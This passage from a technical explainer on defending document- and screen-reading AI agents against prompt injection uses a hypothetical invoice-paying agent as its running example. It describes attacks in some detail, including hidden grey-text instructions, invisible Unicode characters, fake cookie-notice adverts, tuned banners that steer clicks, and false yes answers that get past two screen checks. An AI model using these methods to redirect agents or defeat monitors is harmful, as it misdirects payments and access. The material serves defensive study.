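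The form uses XML, a text format in which a document can refer to other files or web addresses. A vulnerable parser follows these references. According to SecurityWeek, flaws of this type can leak information, trigger requests to other systems, crash the program or sometimes let an attacker run code. An attacker might use such a flaw to read a password file on the firm's server without involving the planner.

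Tika's developers had disclosed the problem in August 2025 as a flaw in the part that handles PDFs. In December they issued a wider warning because the flaw and its fix were in Tika's core, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025). Upgrading only the PDF part could therefore leave a system exposed.

A sandbox limits the damage a hijacked parser can do by running it in isolation. For the invoice, the sandbox could give the parser only that file, no network connection, and strict limits on time and memory, then delete everything except the output. A hijacked parser would then have no passwords to read and no way to send data out. It could still return false text, or a false amount in the correct format, so the planner should trust its output no more than the invoice itself. If the parser crashes or runs out of time, the invoice should go to a clerk. In Liu and Ming's tests, LM Studio,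 a program for running models on a personal computer, timed out on three of the 25 kinds of file.

Content disarm and reconstruction is an older defence against malicious email attachments. The software takes a file apart, keeps only permitted elements such as text, pictures and basic formatting, and builds a new file from them, so it doesn't have to recognise malware. It leaves out scripts, macros, embedded files and, under strict rules, forms like the one in the Tika attack. The software is also a parser, so it needs a sandbox too.

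Standard reconstruction may not stop a prompt injection hidden in white text, because many rules permit such text. A stricter version renders each page as an image and builds the new file only from those images. This removes everything that isn't visible, but it also removes links, form fields and the text that screen readers use. Both versions invalidate any digital signature, because the new file differs from the one the supplier signed. The firm would have to check the signature in a sandbox before reconstruction and keep the original file.

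### Removing invisible characters

Whether a model obeys instructions written in invisible characters can depend on whether it can run code and has been told how to decode them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models trivia questions containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or hints, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, they obeyed between 0% and 11% of the time. When they were also given instructions for decoding the characters, the most susceptible models obeyed 98% to 100% of the time.

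In that test the hints were in the system prompt, which someone who only sends an invoice can't edit. An attacker could instead put the hints in the visible part of a document, but Graves did not try this. Removing invisible characters matters more for an agent that can run code, though removing all of them would damage legitimate text.

| Characters | Possible treatment | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
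| Tag characters, which are invisible copies of basic letters and symbols | Remove them | Emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Zero-width spaces and joiners | Remove long runs | Removing single ones as well breaks Persian, Indic scripts and some emoji |
| Variation selectors, which change how the previous character looks | Keep at most one per character | Removing all of them changes some emoji and the characters in some Japanese names |
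| Controls for left-to-right and right-to-left text | Remove them from code and flag them elsewhere | Text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English |
| Full-width letters, joined letters and superscripts | Replace them with ordinary characters | "10²" becomes "102" |
| Letters that look alike in different alphabets | Flag words that mix alphabets | Replacing the letters would garble Russian or Greek |

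*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that there are 256 variation selectors. That is more than enough to encode a message if a filter allows long runs of them.

Code needs particular care. Direction controls can make a program look different from what the computer runs, so developers have good reason to remove them. But some programs contain unusual characters on purpose, for example to test how they handle foreign names. If the converter changes a character, a coding agent's edits can fail, as they did with Pictionary, or the agent may write the changed character back into the file.

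A filter should check the text after normalisation, and the planner should receive exactly the text it checked. Otherwise, an attacker could use invisible characters to split up a phrase that the filter would have caught.

The invoice's fixed fields can have much stricter rules. The amount needs only digits and a decimal point, so software can reject anything else without trying to repair it. If a supplier's name contained a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, it would not match the firm's records, and the invoice would go to the clerk.

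## What the planner no longer knows after conversion

Conversion can harm an agent even when nobody is attacking it, because the text leaves out things the agent needs. It can lose content, such as the layout of a page, a chart or a speaker's tone. It can lose exactness, when a digit or a name comes out wrong. It can also lose evidence of origin, meaning who said something, where it appeared on the page and how visible it was. Losing evidence of origin harms security most, because an agent needs that evidence to decide whose instructions to follow.

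### Charts, forms and photographs

In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the same questions about documents of up to 50 pages. The models received each document as recognised text, page images or both. The table shows the four models' average share of correct answers.

| Documents | Text | Page images | Both |
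|---|---|---|---|
| A company's support articles | 63.0% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Public reports, papers and manuals | 57.1% | 65.6% | 64.2% |

Using text alone lowered scores by seven to nine points. The support articles favor images, since almost 94% of the questions about them needed visual evidence or a combination of words and pictures. On 19% to 25% of questions, depending on the model and documents, only one of the two formats led to the right answer, and sometimes that format was text. Text also cost about half as much and took about half the time.

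*OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that powerful models extracted fields from business documents about as well from images alone as from images and recognised text together. A transcript seems to add little when the model can see the page, but this comparison doesn't show how well models do with the transcript alone.

When a converter flattens a form into lines, the text no longer shows which label was next to which value. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) describes models attaching values to the wrong labels for this reason. On an invoice, a model could mistake last month's balance for the total. Keeping the structure helps. In *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025), adding plain recognised text to page images lowered accuracy on long documents from 38.9% to 37.0%, while adding text that preserved the structure of tables and figures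 raised it.

Photographs are harder to replace with words. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe 657 images, then gave only the descriptions to a text model, which answered over 33,000 multiple-choice questions. Scores were about 9 points lower with GPT-5's descriptions than with the images themselves, and about 16 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. For GPT-5, the gap was 5 points on shopping pages and 14 on scenes meant for robots, where positions and actions matter more. These are 2025 models, so the gaps may have narrowed.

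Increasing the average description length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points, but increasing it further to 471 added less than half a point. OpenClaw's default limit of 500 characters allows roughly 80 words, so its descriptions probably leave out a lot that longer ones would keep.

### Screens described as text

For websites and apps, text can be a better format than screenshots. Software often provides an accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels for screen readers that agents can also read. The tree comes from the program itself and can include facts that a picture lacks. *Tactile* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot that shows the word "Send" but not whether it belongs to a working button.

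In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on 519 website tasks, giving them either a text version of each page or screenshots alone. These are the shares of tasks the models completed on the unmodified sites.

| Model | Text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
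| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 33.7% |

The text and screenshot agents ran on different control software, so the format explains only part of the difference.

Results also depend on what the text includes. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues tested web agents on 330 office tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.4% from the accessibility tree, 53.6% when it also had a screenshot, and 67.0% from the page's HTML with layout information. A smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, completed 46.4% from the tree but 27.6% from the HTML. The HTML was about eight times as long, and the small model often tried to use page elements that didn't exist.

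Layout information probably helped the stronger models see which elements covered others. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes an agent that read a flattened tree and kept trying to use a flight-booking page that was covered by a privacy notice. With a screenshot, the agent saw the notice but clicked in the wrong place. *EntWorld* (2026) found that agents using business software did best with both formats and worst with screenshots alone.

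Accessibility trees also have gaps. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens. About 43% of the elements that needed a description lacked one, as did 73% of input controls, such as text fields and switches. Some of the pictures counted may be purely decorative and so need no description, but an agent that relies on the tree could still easily encounter a switch with no name.

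### Tone and background sound

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* offers a definition of what a transcript loses for a given task:

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

Here $A$ is the audio, $T$ is the transcript and $Y$ is the right answer. $I$ measures how much one reveals about another. The difference should be close to zero for naming the topic of a news story, but not for detecting sarcasm.

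A direct speech model has access to the extra information but may not use it. In the same paper, a chain of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B identified the emotion in television dialogue 51.8% of the time. Three open direct models scored 30% to 44%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. Gemini's advantage was clearer on sarcasm, where it scored 68.1% and the chain 60.0%. Other tests favour direct models more strongly. *AzeroS* (2026) reports that chained systems handle the content of speech well but do poorly where tone matters, and in *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) GPT-4o-Audio led on questions that depended on tone.

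Newer commercial systems can still ignore fear in a caller's voice. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four direct speech systems play a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer. When the caller sounded frightened, the systems approved the transfer in 19 of 20 runs, although three of the four reliably recognised the fear when asked about it. When told to pay attention to the voice and not act on the words alone, the systems escalated the call in 15 of 20 runs. A chained agent could not have detected the fear from an ordinary transcript, but without that instruction the direct systems did hardly any better.

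A few words about a speaker's tone can be more useful to a model than the audio itself. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers who sometimes expressed doubts only through their voices. Two small open speech models found the best option 14.3% of the time from the transcript alone and 15.1% from the transcript and audio. When a model first used the audio to write down whether the customer still had doubts, success rose to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% it reached when the researchers told it whether the customer had doubts. The voices were synthetic, and real hesitation may be harder to detect.

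*VoiceLongMemEval* (2026) uses fuller annotations that record a speaker's pace, pitch, loudness, pauses and emphasis alongside the words. These could restore some of the tone, but the converter might get them wrong.

Chained agents can also struggle when speakers correct themselves. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a chain of Whisper and GPT-4o scored 0.176 on tool-use tasks with self-corrections, compared with 0.588 for GPT-Realtime. The corrections are in the words themselves, so the lower score may come from how Whisper transcribes them or how GPT-4o processes the transcript.

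Background speech is difficult even for models that receive the audio. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included tests in which the important facts were only in overlapping background speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system overall in English, passed 19.8% of these tests, and the average across all tested configurations was 7.0%. Transcribing only the main speaker would remove those facts, but most of these systems missed them anyway.

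### A misread decimal point

A converter can misread a character, or it can write a plausible word that isn't on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026) treats these as different errors, because a transcript with few wrong characters can still contain invented words. Vision-language models seem especially prone to writing likely text instead of what is printed. For *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) changed characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. All five vision-language models they tested transcribed the altered text less accurately than traditional recognisers did. Modern invoices are easier to read, but such a model might still replace an unusual amount or supplier name with a more common one.

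A model that processes speech directly, without a transcript, can also get words wrong. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which such a model replaced "rap" with "rock", a mistake that a pipeline with a correct transcript can avoid.

Suppose an honest supplier sends the bill-paying agent an invoice for €1,000.00 plus €240.00 tax, a total of €1,240.00. The print is faint, so the recogniser misses the decimal point in the total and returns 124000, which is within the fixed format's limit of one million. The planner can't see the page, so it orders a payment of 100 times the amount due.

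*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for values taken from financial documents. The table applies several of them to this mistake and adds a comparison against the firm's own order.

| Check | Only the total loses its decimal point | All three amounts lose theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Net plus tax equals the total | Catches it | Misses it, because 100,000 + 24,000 = 124,000 |
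| The recognised amount has two decimal places | Catches it | Catches it |
| A second, independent model reads the same amount | Catches it if that model sees the point | Catches it if that model sees the points |
| The total is in its usual place on the page | Misses it | Misses it |
| The amount matches the order | Catches it | Catches it |

Software has to check the decimal places before it converts the recognised characters to a number, because 124000 and 124000.00 become the same number. Comparing the invoice with the order is the most dependable check because it doesn't rely on a second correct reading of the page, but it works only if the firm recorded an order.

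Asking the model how confident it is helps much less. Jin and colleagues measured the chance that a correct value would get a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own scores and repeated answers reached 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 for the combined checks. Asking the same model five times was no better than asking it for a score, because it often repeated the same mistake.

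With a target error rate of at most 10% among accepted values, the combined checks let 49% to 72% of fields through without human review, compared with at most 7% using the models' own signals. A firm would want a much lower error rate before making payments automatically, so its clerk would have to review more fields.

### A stranger's sign and the user's note

Suppose the user photographs an office noticeboard and asks the agent to deal with the reminders on it. The user's handwritten note says to pay the printer on Friday. Next to it is a card from a visitor that says to pay a courier today. The handwriting, paper and position could help someone tell them apart, but the transcript contains two similar lines:

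- Pay the printer on Friday.
- Pay the courier today.

If the agent treats the transcript as the user's wishes, the visitor can give it orders with access only to the noticeboard, not to the user's account or files. A model that saw the photograph might distinguish the visitor's text from the user's wishes, but a developer couldn't rely on that.

The same confusion happens with voices, even without a transcript. *Still Between Us?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's audio model often treated several speakers as one user, so a person who interrupted could cancel the user's request. Xiong and colleagues tested whether systems would let one person authorise something that only another person controlled. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76.0% of the English cases correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 79.2%. The strongest systems made mistakes about whose requests and permissions applied even when they had clean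 transcripts.

*Voice Agents* (2026) points out that even a correctly identified speaker may lack the authority to request a particular action, such as a payment.

### Labels that the converter doesn't write

Labels for source, position and confidence could restore some of the missing evidence, but not if they are just more words in the transcript. The visitor could write "Note from the account holder" on the card, and the converter would copy it into the transcript. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by writing style than by the markers meant to identify the speaker. Even a statement that the following text comes from the user can mislead them.

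Trusted software should therefore create the labels and keep them in separate fields. For the invoice with the grey line, the record might look like this:

| Text | Source | Position | Appearance | Reading confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total €1,240.00 | Email attachment | Page 1, lower right | 10-point black on white | 0.98 |
| Instruction to change the bank account | Email attachment | Page 1, bottom edge | 5-point pale grey on white | 0.95 |

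The software can record the source because it fetched the attachment. A text recogniser supplies the position of each word, and ordinary code can measure each word's size and contrast from the pixels at that position. The recogniser's high confidence score for the grey line means only that it read the line clearly.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) shows how this can work when a language model extracts the values. Software looks for each value among the words a text recogniser found, locates it on the page and calculates a confidence score from the match, so it doesn't have to rely on the model for the value's location. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) also gives each field a confidence score and a location, along with a decision to accept it or send it for review. An attacker who fools the recogniser could still distort the position or confidence, but not the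 record of which file the text came from.

The labels have to stay with the text as the agent works. *LMLineage* (2026) records the type of source, its exact origin (such as a file name or web address), and a confidence weight for each sentence. It points to a position in the original document instead of storing another copy, and the labels carry over when the agent reuses the text.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) notes that an earlier system, NeuroTaint, labels text only when a tool returns it, not when software decodes the image. By then, the tool may have mixed words from the image with words from elsewhere. Labelling the text at conversion avoids this, and a digital signature would show whether anything changed the labels afterwards.

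Even good labels can't show who wrote each reminder, only that both came from the same photograph. The safe rule is to treat everything in the photograph as untrusted, including the user's own note, and ask the user before paying anyone. Software should enforce that rule, as policies do in FIDES.

### General descriptions and specific questions

A developer can ask the converter to describe a picture or to answer a particular question about it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 answered almost 98% of questions correctly when it had the image and the question together, about nine percentage points more than a text model that had only GPT-5's general description. The description had to cover whatever someone might ask later, and it left out some details.

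Giving the converter a long list of topics to cover doesn't solve this. When Yang and colleagues listed the kinds of detail to include, such as colours and table structure, captions became less useful in 23 of 25 categories. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.8% to 72.4%. The models tended to fill in the list with brief entries that left out the details.

Labels work better when they answer a question tied to the task. In the customer simulations by Liu and colleagues, general emotion labels raised the success rate to between 29.0% and 32.5%, while a label for whether the customer still had doubts raised it to 39.6%. The agent could use the specific label to decide whether to keep asking questions or stop.

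If the agent needs only the invoice total, asking for the total is better than asking for a description. But questions about the amount, currency and supplier won't reveal a stamp that says "PAID" or a handwritten note that half the goods arrived broken. A general description might mention either. The developer can add a yes/no question about whether the invoice has been paid, but only if they think of it.

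The converter could also answer a broader question, such as whether anything on the page needs a person's attention. If it answered yes, the invoice would go to a clerk, and none of its text would reach the planner. This would probably catch many unusual invoices that aren't attacks, but an attacker who controlled the converter could make it answer no.

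## Whether fixed-format answers can still steer the agent

A fixed format keeps an attacker's commands out of the planner, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is true. If the answer gives an invoice total as €12,400 instead of €1,240, the false figure still fits its field, and the agent pays ten times what the firm owes while following its user's instructions.

### Control flow and data flow

A program's control flow is the set of actions it can take, their order and the conditions for each. Its data flow is the movement of values through those actions and conditions. Suppose the planner writes this program before anything untrusted has been read:

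```
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", page, format=Amount)
ordered = ask_quarantined("Is this for paper?", page, format=YesNo)
if ordered and amount <= 2000:
    pay(supplier="Acme Paper", amount=amount)
else:
    send_to_clerk(page)
```

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can't make this program email the firm's customer list, because none of its code does that. The attacker can still choose any payment up to €2,000 and decide whether the clerk sees the invoice.

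If $\pi$ is the program and $X_i$ is the set of values that the format allows for answer $i$, the agent's behaviour must fall within

$$\{\pi(x_1, \dots, x_n) : x_i \in X_i\}$$

Protecting the control flow stops an attacker from changing the agent's plan, but the attacker can still choose the fixed-format answers that the plan uses. The agent is therefore only as safe as the worst outcome those answers can produce.

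The change to Bob's email address was an attack of this kind, and *SPA* (2026) gives a similar example with a bank account. *PIPES* (2026) considers attacks in which an outsider controls a single field, such as a shop's product data or the body of an email.

### Planning for an unseen screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. These agents normally take a new screenshot before every step, which exposes the planner to anything a stranger has put on the screen. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because they are hard to apply to such agents. A policy can allow or block a payment based on its amount and recipient, but the same click could log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is under the pointer.

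The planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole program at the start, with a branch for every situation it can anticipate. A quarantined vision model answers the program's queries about the screen. The programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run in a given attempt. On average, 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's reading of the screen, and an attacker could target each of those.

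The programs repeat a cycle of observing, verifying and acting. In one example, the user wants to browse a database of natural products, and the program first has to deal with any cookie notice:

1. **Observe.** The program requests a list of the elements on the page and stores it in a variable. At other points it asks for a short summary of the screenshot.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the stored text with a statement the planner wrote in advance, that a cookie notice with a consent button is visible. It answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and only OK leads to the branch for cookie notices.
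3. **Act.** The program asks the vision model for the coordinates of the consent button. If it gets none, it searches the page's structure and then tries other descriptions of the button. It clicks, and the software checks whether the screen changed.

The text stored in the first step can contain an attacker's words. The model in the second step reads them, so they can influence which branch runs even though they never reach the planner.

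### Results on OSWorld

*OSWorld* (2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Scripts set up each task and score the result, but they can't properly score 30 of the tasks, which count as successes by default. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

Foerster and colleagues ran three models as unprotected agents, with a limit of 15 steps, and recorded which tasks each one solved. They then tested the isolated design on the tasks each model had solved, using that model for vision. They also ran the isolated design on all 339 scoreable tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

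| Tasks | First attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| 76 that OpenCUA-32B had solved | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| 60 that UI-TARS had solved | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| All 339 scoreable tasks, with UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The headline result, that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, is the 56.9% in the first row. That figure is from a comparison of five attempts with isolation to one attempt without. On the first attempt, the isolated agent solved 31 of the 109 tasks.

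The reported gain of up to 19% for small models is relative, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all OSWorld tasks, and compares three attempts with one. On its first attempt, the isolated UI-TARS agent solved 51 tasks, fewer than the 60 that UI-TARS had solved alone. The separate planner probably contributed a lot to the extra successes. On the same 60 tasks, changing the vision model shifted the best-of-five score by only about three points, while nine planners tested on 17 tasks solved between 4 and 12 of them.

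*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using the same model with and without isolation and allowing up to five attempts in both cases. Isolation lowered Sonnet 5's score from 51.0% to 38.8% and Kimi K2.5's from 42.1% to 25.5% on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld with extra tools. These agents could take only 20 steps per attempt. Without isolation and with up to 100 steps, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on a revised OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

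This design may work less well for longer tasks. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and in some, messages that arrive partway through change what the agent should do. A planner that commits to a program at the start would have to anticipate those messages.

Foerster and colleagues' design adds a moderate amount of computation. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on a 17-task sample, and cost about 32 cents per task for up to five attempts, not counting the vision model, which ran locally. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, performed about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

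### Five attempts and one payment

A best-of-five score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. Foerster and colleagues call it an upper bound because it assumes someone can always pick the successful attempt. OSWorld's scoring script does this, but a user with a new task has no such script.

An automatic judge could do the picking, but it makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a successful attempt with probability $\tau$ and a failed one with probability $f$. If the agent delivers a random accepted attempt out of $N$, then in the notation of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026),

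$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = a + f(1 - p)$$

The fraction is the chance that an accepted attempt is right, and the bracket is the chance that the judge accepts at least one.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates on OSWorld. A simple judge accepted 75.0% of successful runs and 27.9% of failed ones. The paper's own judge, which inspects files and settings as well as the screen, accepted 71.3% and 13.9%. With $p = 0.284$ and five independent attempts, a perfect judge would deliver a success 81% of the time, the paper's judge 56% and the simple judge 48%. Because some tasks fail nearly every time, the isolated agent's actual best-of-five score was 57% rather than 81%, and real judges would also deliver less than these estimates.

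A weak judge can make results worse. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), the best judge raised success from 22.9% with one attempt to 45.5% when choosing among ten, but with GPT-5.2 as the judge, success was slightly lower than with a single attempt. If a judge's input includes the screen, it also includes anything an attacker put there.

A simpler objection is that five successful attempts by the bill-paying agent would pay the supplier five times. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but resetting it wouldn't reverse payments already made.

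Zingrillo and colleagues avoid the problem by merging five plans into one program before anything runs. With UI-TARS for vision, merging raised first-attempt successes from 78 to 105 out of 361 tasks. It cost about 59 cents per task, compared with 33 cents for standard planning with retries.

### Fake cookie notices and altered advertisements

Foerster and colleagues call the main remaining threat "branch steering". An attacker makes the vision model return a correctly formatted answer that sends the program down a branch the planner wrote for another purpose.

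Their simplest attack uses an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Almost any plan for using the web includes a step to dismiss such notices, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the task. The program queries the vision model for the location of the consent button, receives the coordinates of the fake one, and clicks it, which opens the attacker's website. Advertising services usually check where a banner leads. The researchers got around this by first sending the agent to a harmless site that didn't check its own banners, where a second fake notice led to the hostile page.

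In another attack, the researchers had full access to the UI-TARS model and adjusted the pixels of a banner on a drugs.com page until the model gave the wrong click coordinates. When asked for the natural products database, it gave the coordinates of a link to a particular drug. Its output also described the drug as a natural product, which made the answer look reasonable to anyone checking it. The banner only had to change where the agent clicked, unlike an altered picture that plants text in a caption.

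An attacker's options depend on what the plan already contains. Redirecting the agent takes one false answer. Foerster and colleagues reason that stealing money through a website takes at least two false answers that agree, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button. They add that the theft works only if the user's task already involves a payment. This requirement protects most users, but not those of the bill-paying agent, whose plans always include a payment.

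### A false yes

Branch steering also works on short answers about text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the planner see web pages with all outside content hidden behind labels. To learn about a hidden item, the planner asks a quarantined model for a fixed-format answer. None of the planted commands they tested on GitLab, a site for software projects, got through.

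They then assumed that an attacker could make the quarantined model give any answer in the permitted format, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search for attacks. Most only spoiled the user's task, but two affected security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The planner can't read the project names, so it has the quarantined model check whether each one is "dotfiles" and acts on the first yes. A false yes gives Marko access to the wrong project. In the other, the agent gives a stranger access because the stranger's username starts with the same letters as the intended person's.

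Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. This should work when the real project is on the list, because each question covers only one item and the attacker's project name can't change the answer about the real one. If the real project is on another page, the false yes is the only yes, so this check doesn't detect the tampering.

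An invoice has only one total, so no other answers can dilute or expose a false one, as other review scores can for the shopping agent.

### Checking the screen twice

Foerster and colleagues tested two checks on the vision model's answers. In one, the page-structure check, another model compares each answer with the browser's list of the page's elements. A standard Google banner is labeled "Advertisement" in that list, which can expose a fake notice. But some banners let advertisers supply their own code, which the researchers used to replace the label with one for a cookie notice.

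In the agreement check, a model from a different company looks at the screenshot and judges whether the answer fits the question.

| Check | Fake notices caught | False alarms on web tasks | False alarms on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure, against standard banners | 6 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Agreement, against banners with their own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

The samples are small and each check was tested against a different attack, so the table can't show which is better. Neither looks reliable enough to depend on. If one web task in 1,000 contained a fake notice, a check with these error rates would miss it about half the time and stop about 375 of the other 999 tasks. Nearly all the false alarms came from real cookie notices that the checks flagged as fake. A stricter check would catch more attacks but also stop more harmless tasks, while a check for only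 a narrow kind of fake would miss other attacks.

The tuned banner got past both checks even when the researchers made them strict enough to cause many false alarms. The page's structure was normal, and the vision model's explanation matched the question. The checks also raised token use from 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent to 6.57 times.

### Limits attached to each branch

COBRA, the system that Zingrillo and colleagues presented in October 2026, limits the effects of a false answer. Before the agent sees anything untrusted, the planner attaches limits to every branch of its plan, such as which websites and tools the agent may use and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks the requests leaving the computer. Unlike a click, the web request it triggers has a fixed meaning and may include an amount and a recipient. If the plan allows a price of $40 and the request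 contains a price of $80, the software blocks it.

The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks to test this. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, 89.5% against the earlier isolated design, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of the earlier design's performance on tasks without attacks and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 test cases.

The finding of zero successful attacks is limited evidence of safety. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, so a false value within the limits wouldn't count. The planner also sets those limits, and may set them too loosely. The attacker in this study could not adapt to the particular plan, while Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan.

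COBRA's precision also depends on having an approved description of what each website can do. Without one, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without descriptions and none with them. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of a permitted comment, which COBRA can't check. Few websites publish such descriptions, so users would have to review software-generated ones.

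Some important values never appear in a request. A shop's checkout may send only item numbers and show the total on the screen. COBRA then has to get the price from the vision model, and an advertisement or review next to it could show a false price. Emails sent directly from a mail program and changes to local files also bypass COBRA's checks.

### Remedies for a false amount

The bill-paying agent can use several of these ideas. In the table, the invoice is for €1,240, but a hijacked quarantined model reports €12,400.

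| Remedy | Effect on the false amount | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of €2,000 per payment | Blocks it | False amounts below €2,000, and honest bills above it |
| Supplier's account from the firm's records | Doesn't block it, but the money goes to the real supplier | Overpayment, and suppliers who cheat |
| Amount from the firm's own order | Pays €1,240 whatever the page says | Bills without an order, missing goods and repeat payments |
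| User confirmation | Blocks it if the user notices | Tired users, and requests that show only the false amount |
| Second model reads the page | Blocks it if that model reads €1,240 | Attacks that fool both models, and false alarms |

A spending limit is the easiest to guarantee, because software can enforce it without knowing whether the amount is right. A limit on each payment needs a monthly cap as well. With a limit of $L$ per payment, $n$ payments a month and a monthly cap of $C$, the firm can't pay out more than $\min(nL, C)$ a month. For 30 payments of up to €2,000 each, that is €60,000 without a cap, or €20,000 with a €20,000 cap. But an attacker who uses up the cap with false amounts can stop the firm from paying its legitimate bills.

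Checking the invoice against the order gives much tighter control. If the software accepts an invoice only when it is within 2% of the order, the firm can overpay by at most €24.80 on this bill. The order has to come from a person or another trusted source. If the agent also creates orders from incoming emails, an attacker can send a false order and then a matching invoice.

COBRA asks the user for missing values before the agent opens anything untrusted, so a hostile page can't flood the user with questions. That works for a supplier's name, but the user may not know the total until the invoice arrives. If the agent asks for confirmation later, it should show the amount next to the relevant part of the original page so that the user can compare them. Similarly, when a task needs free text, Nikolić and colleagues show the user the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer before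 the planner receives the answer. Their guarantee then depends on the user never approving something malicious.

A second reading is most useful for bills with no matching order, because the firm has nothing else to compare the total with. The results of the screen checks are a reason not to rely on a second reading alone.

When a bill has an order, the firm can take the account and amount from its own records and use the page only to identify the order. A false answer could still make the agent pay the wrong order or pay before the goods arrive. Software can prevent both by requiring a delivery record for the order before payment and closing the order afterwards.
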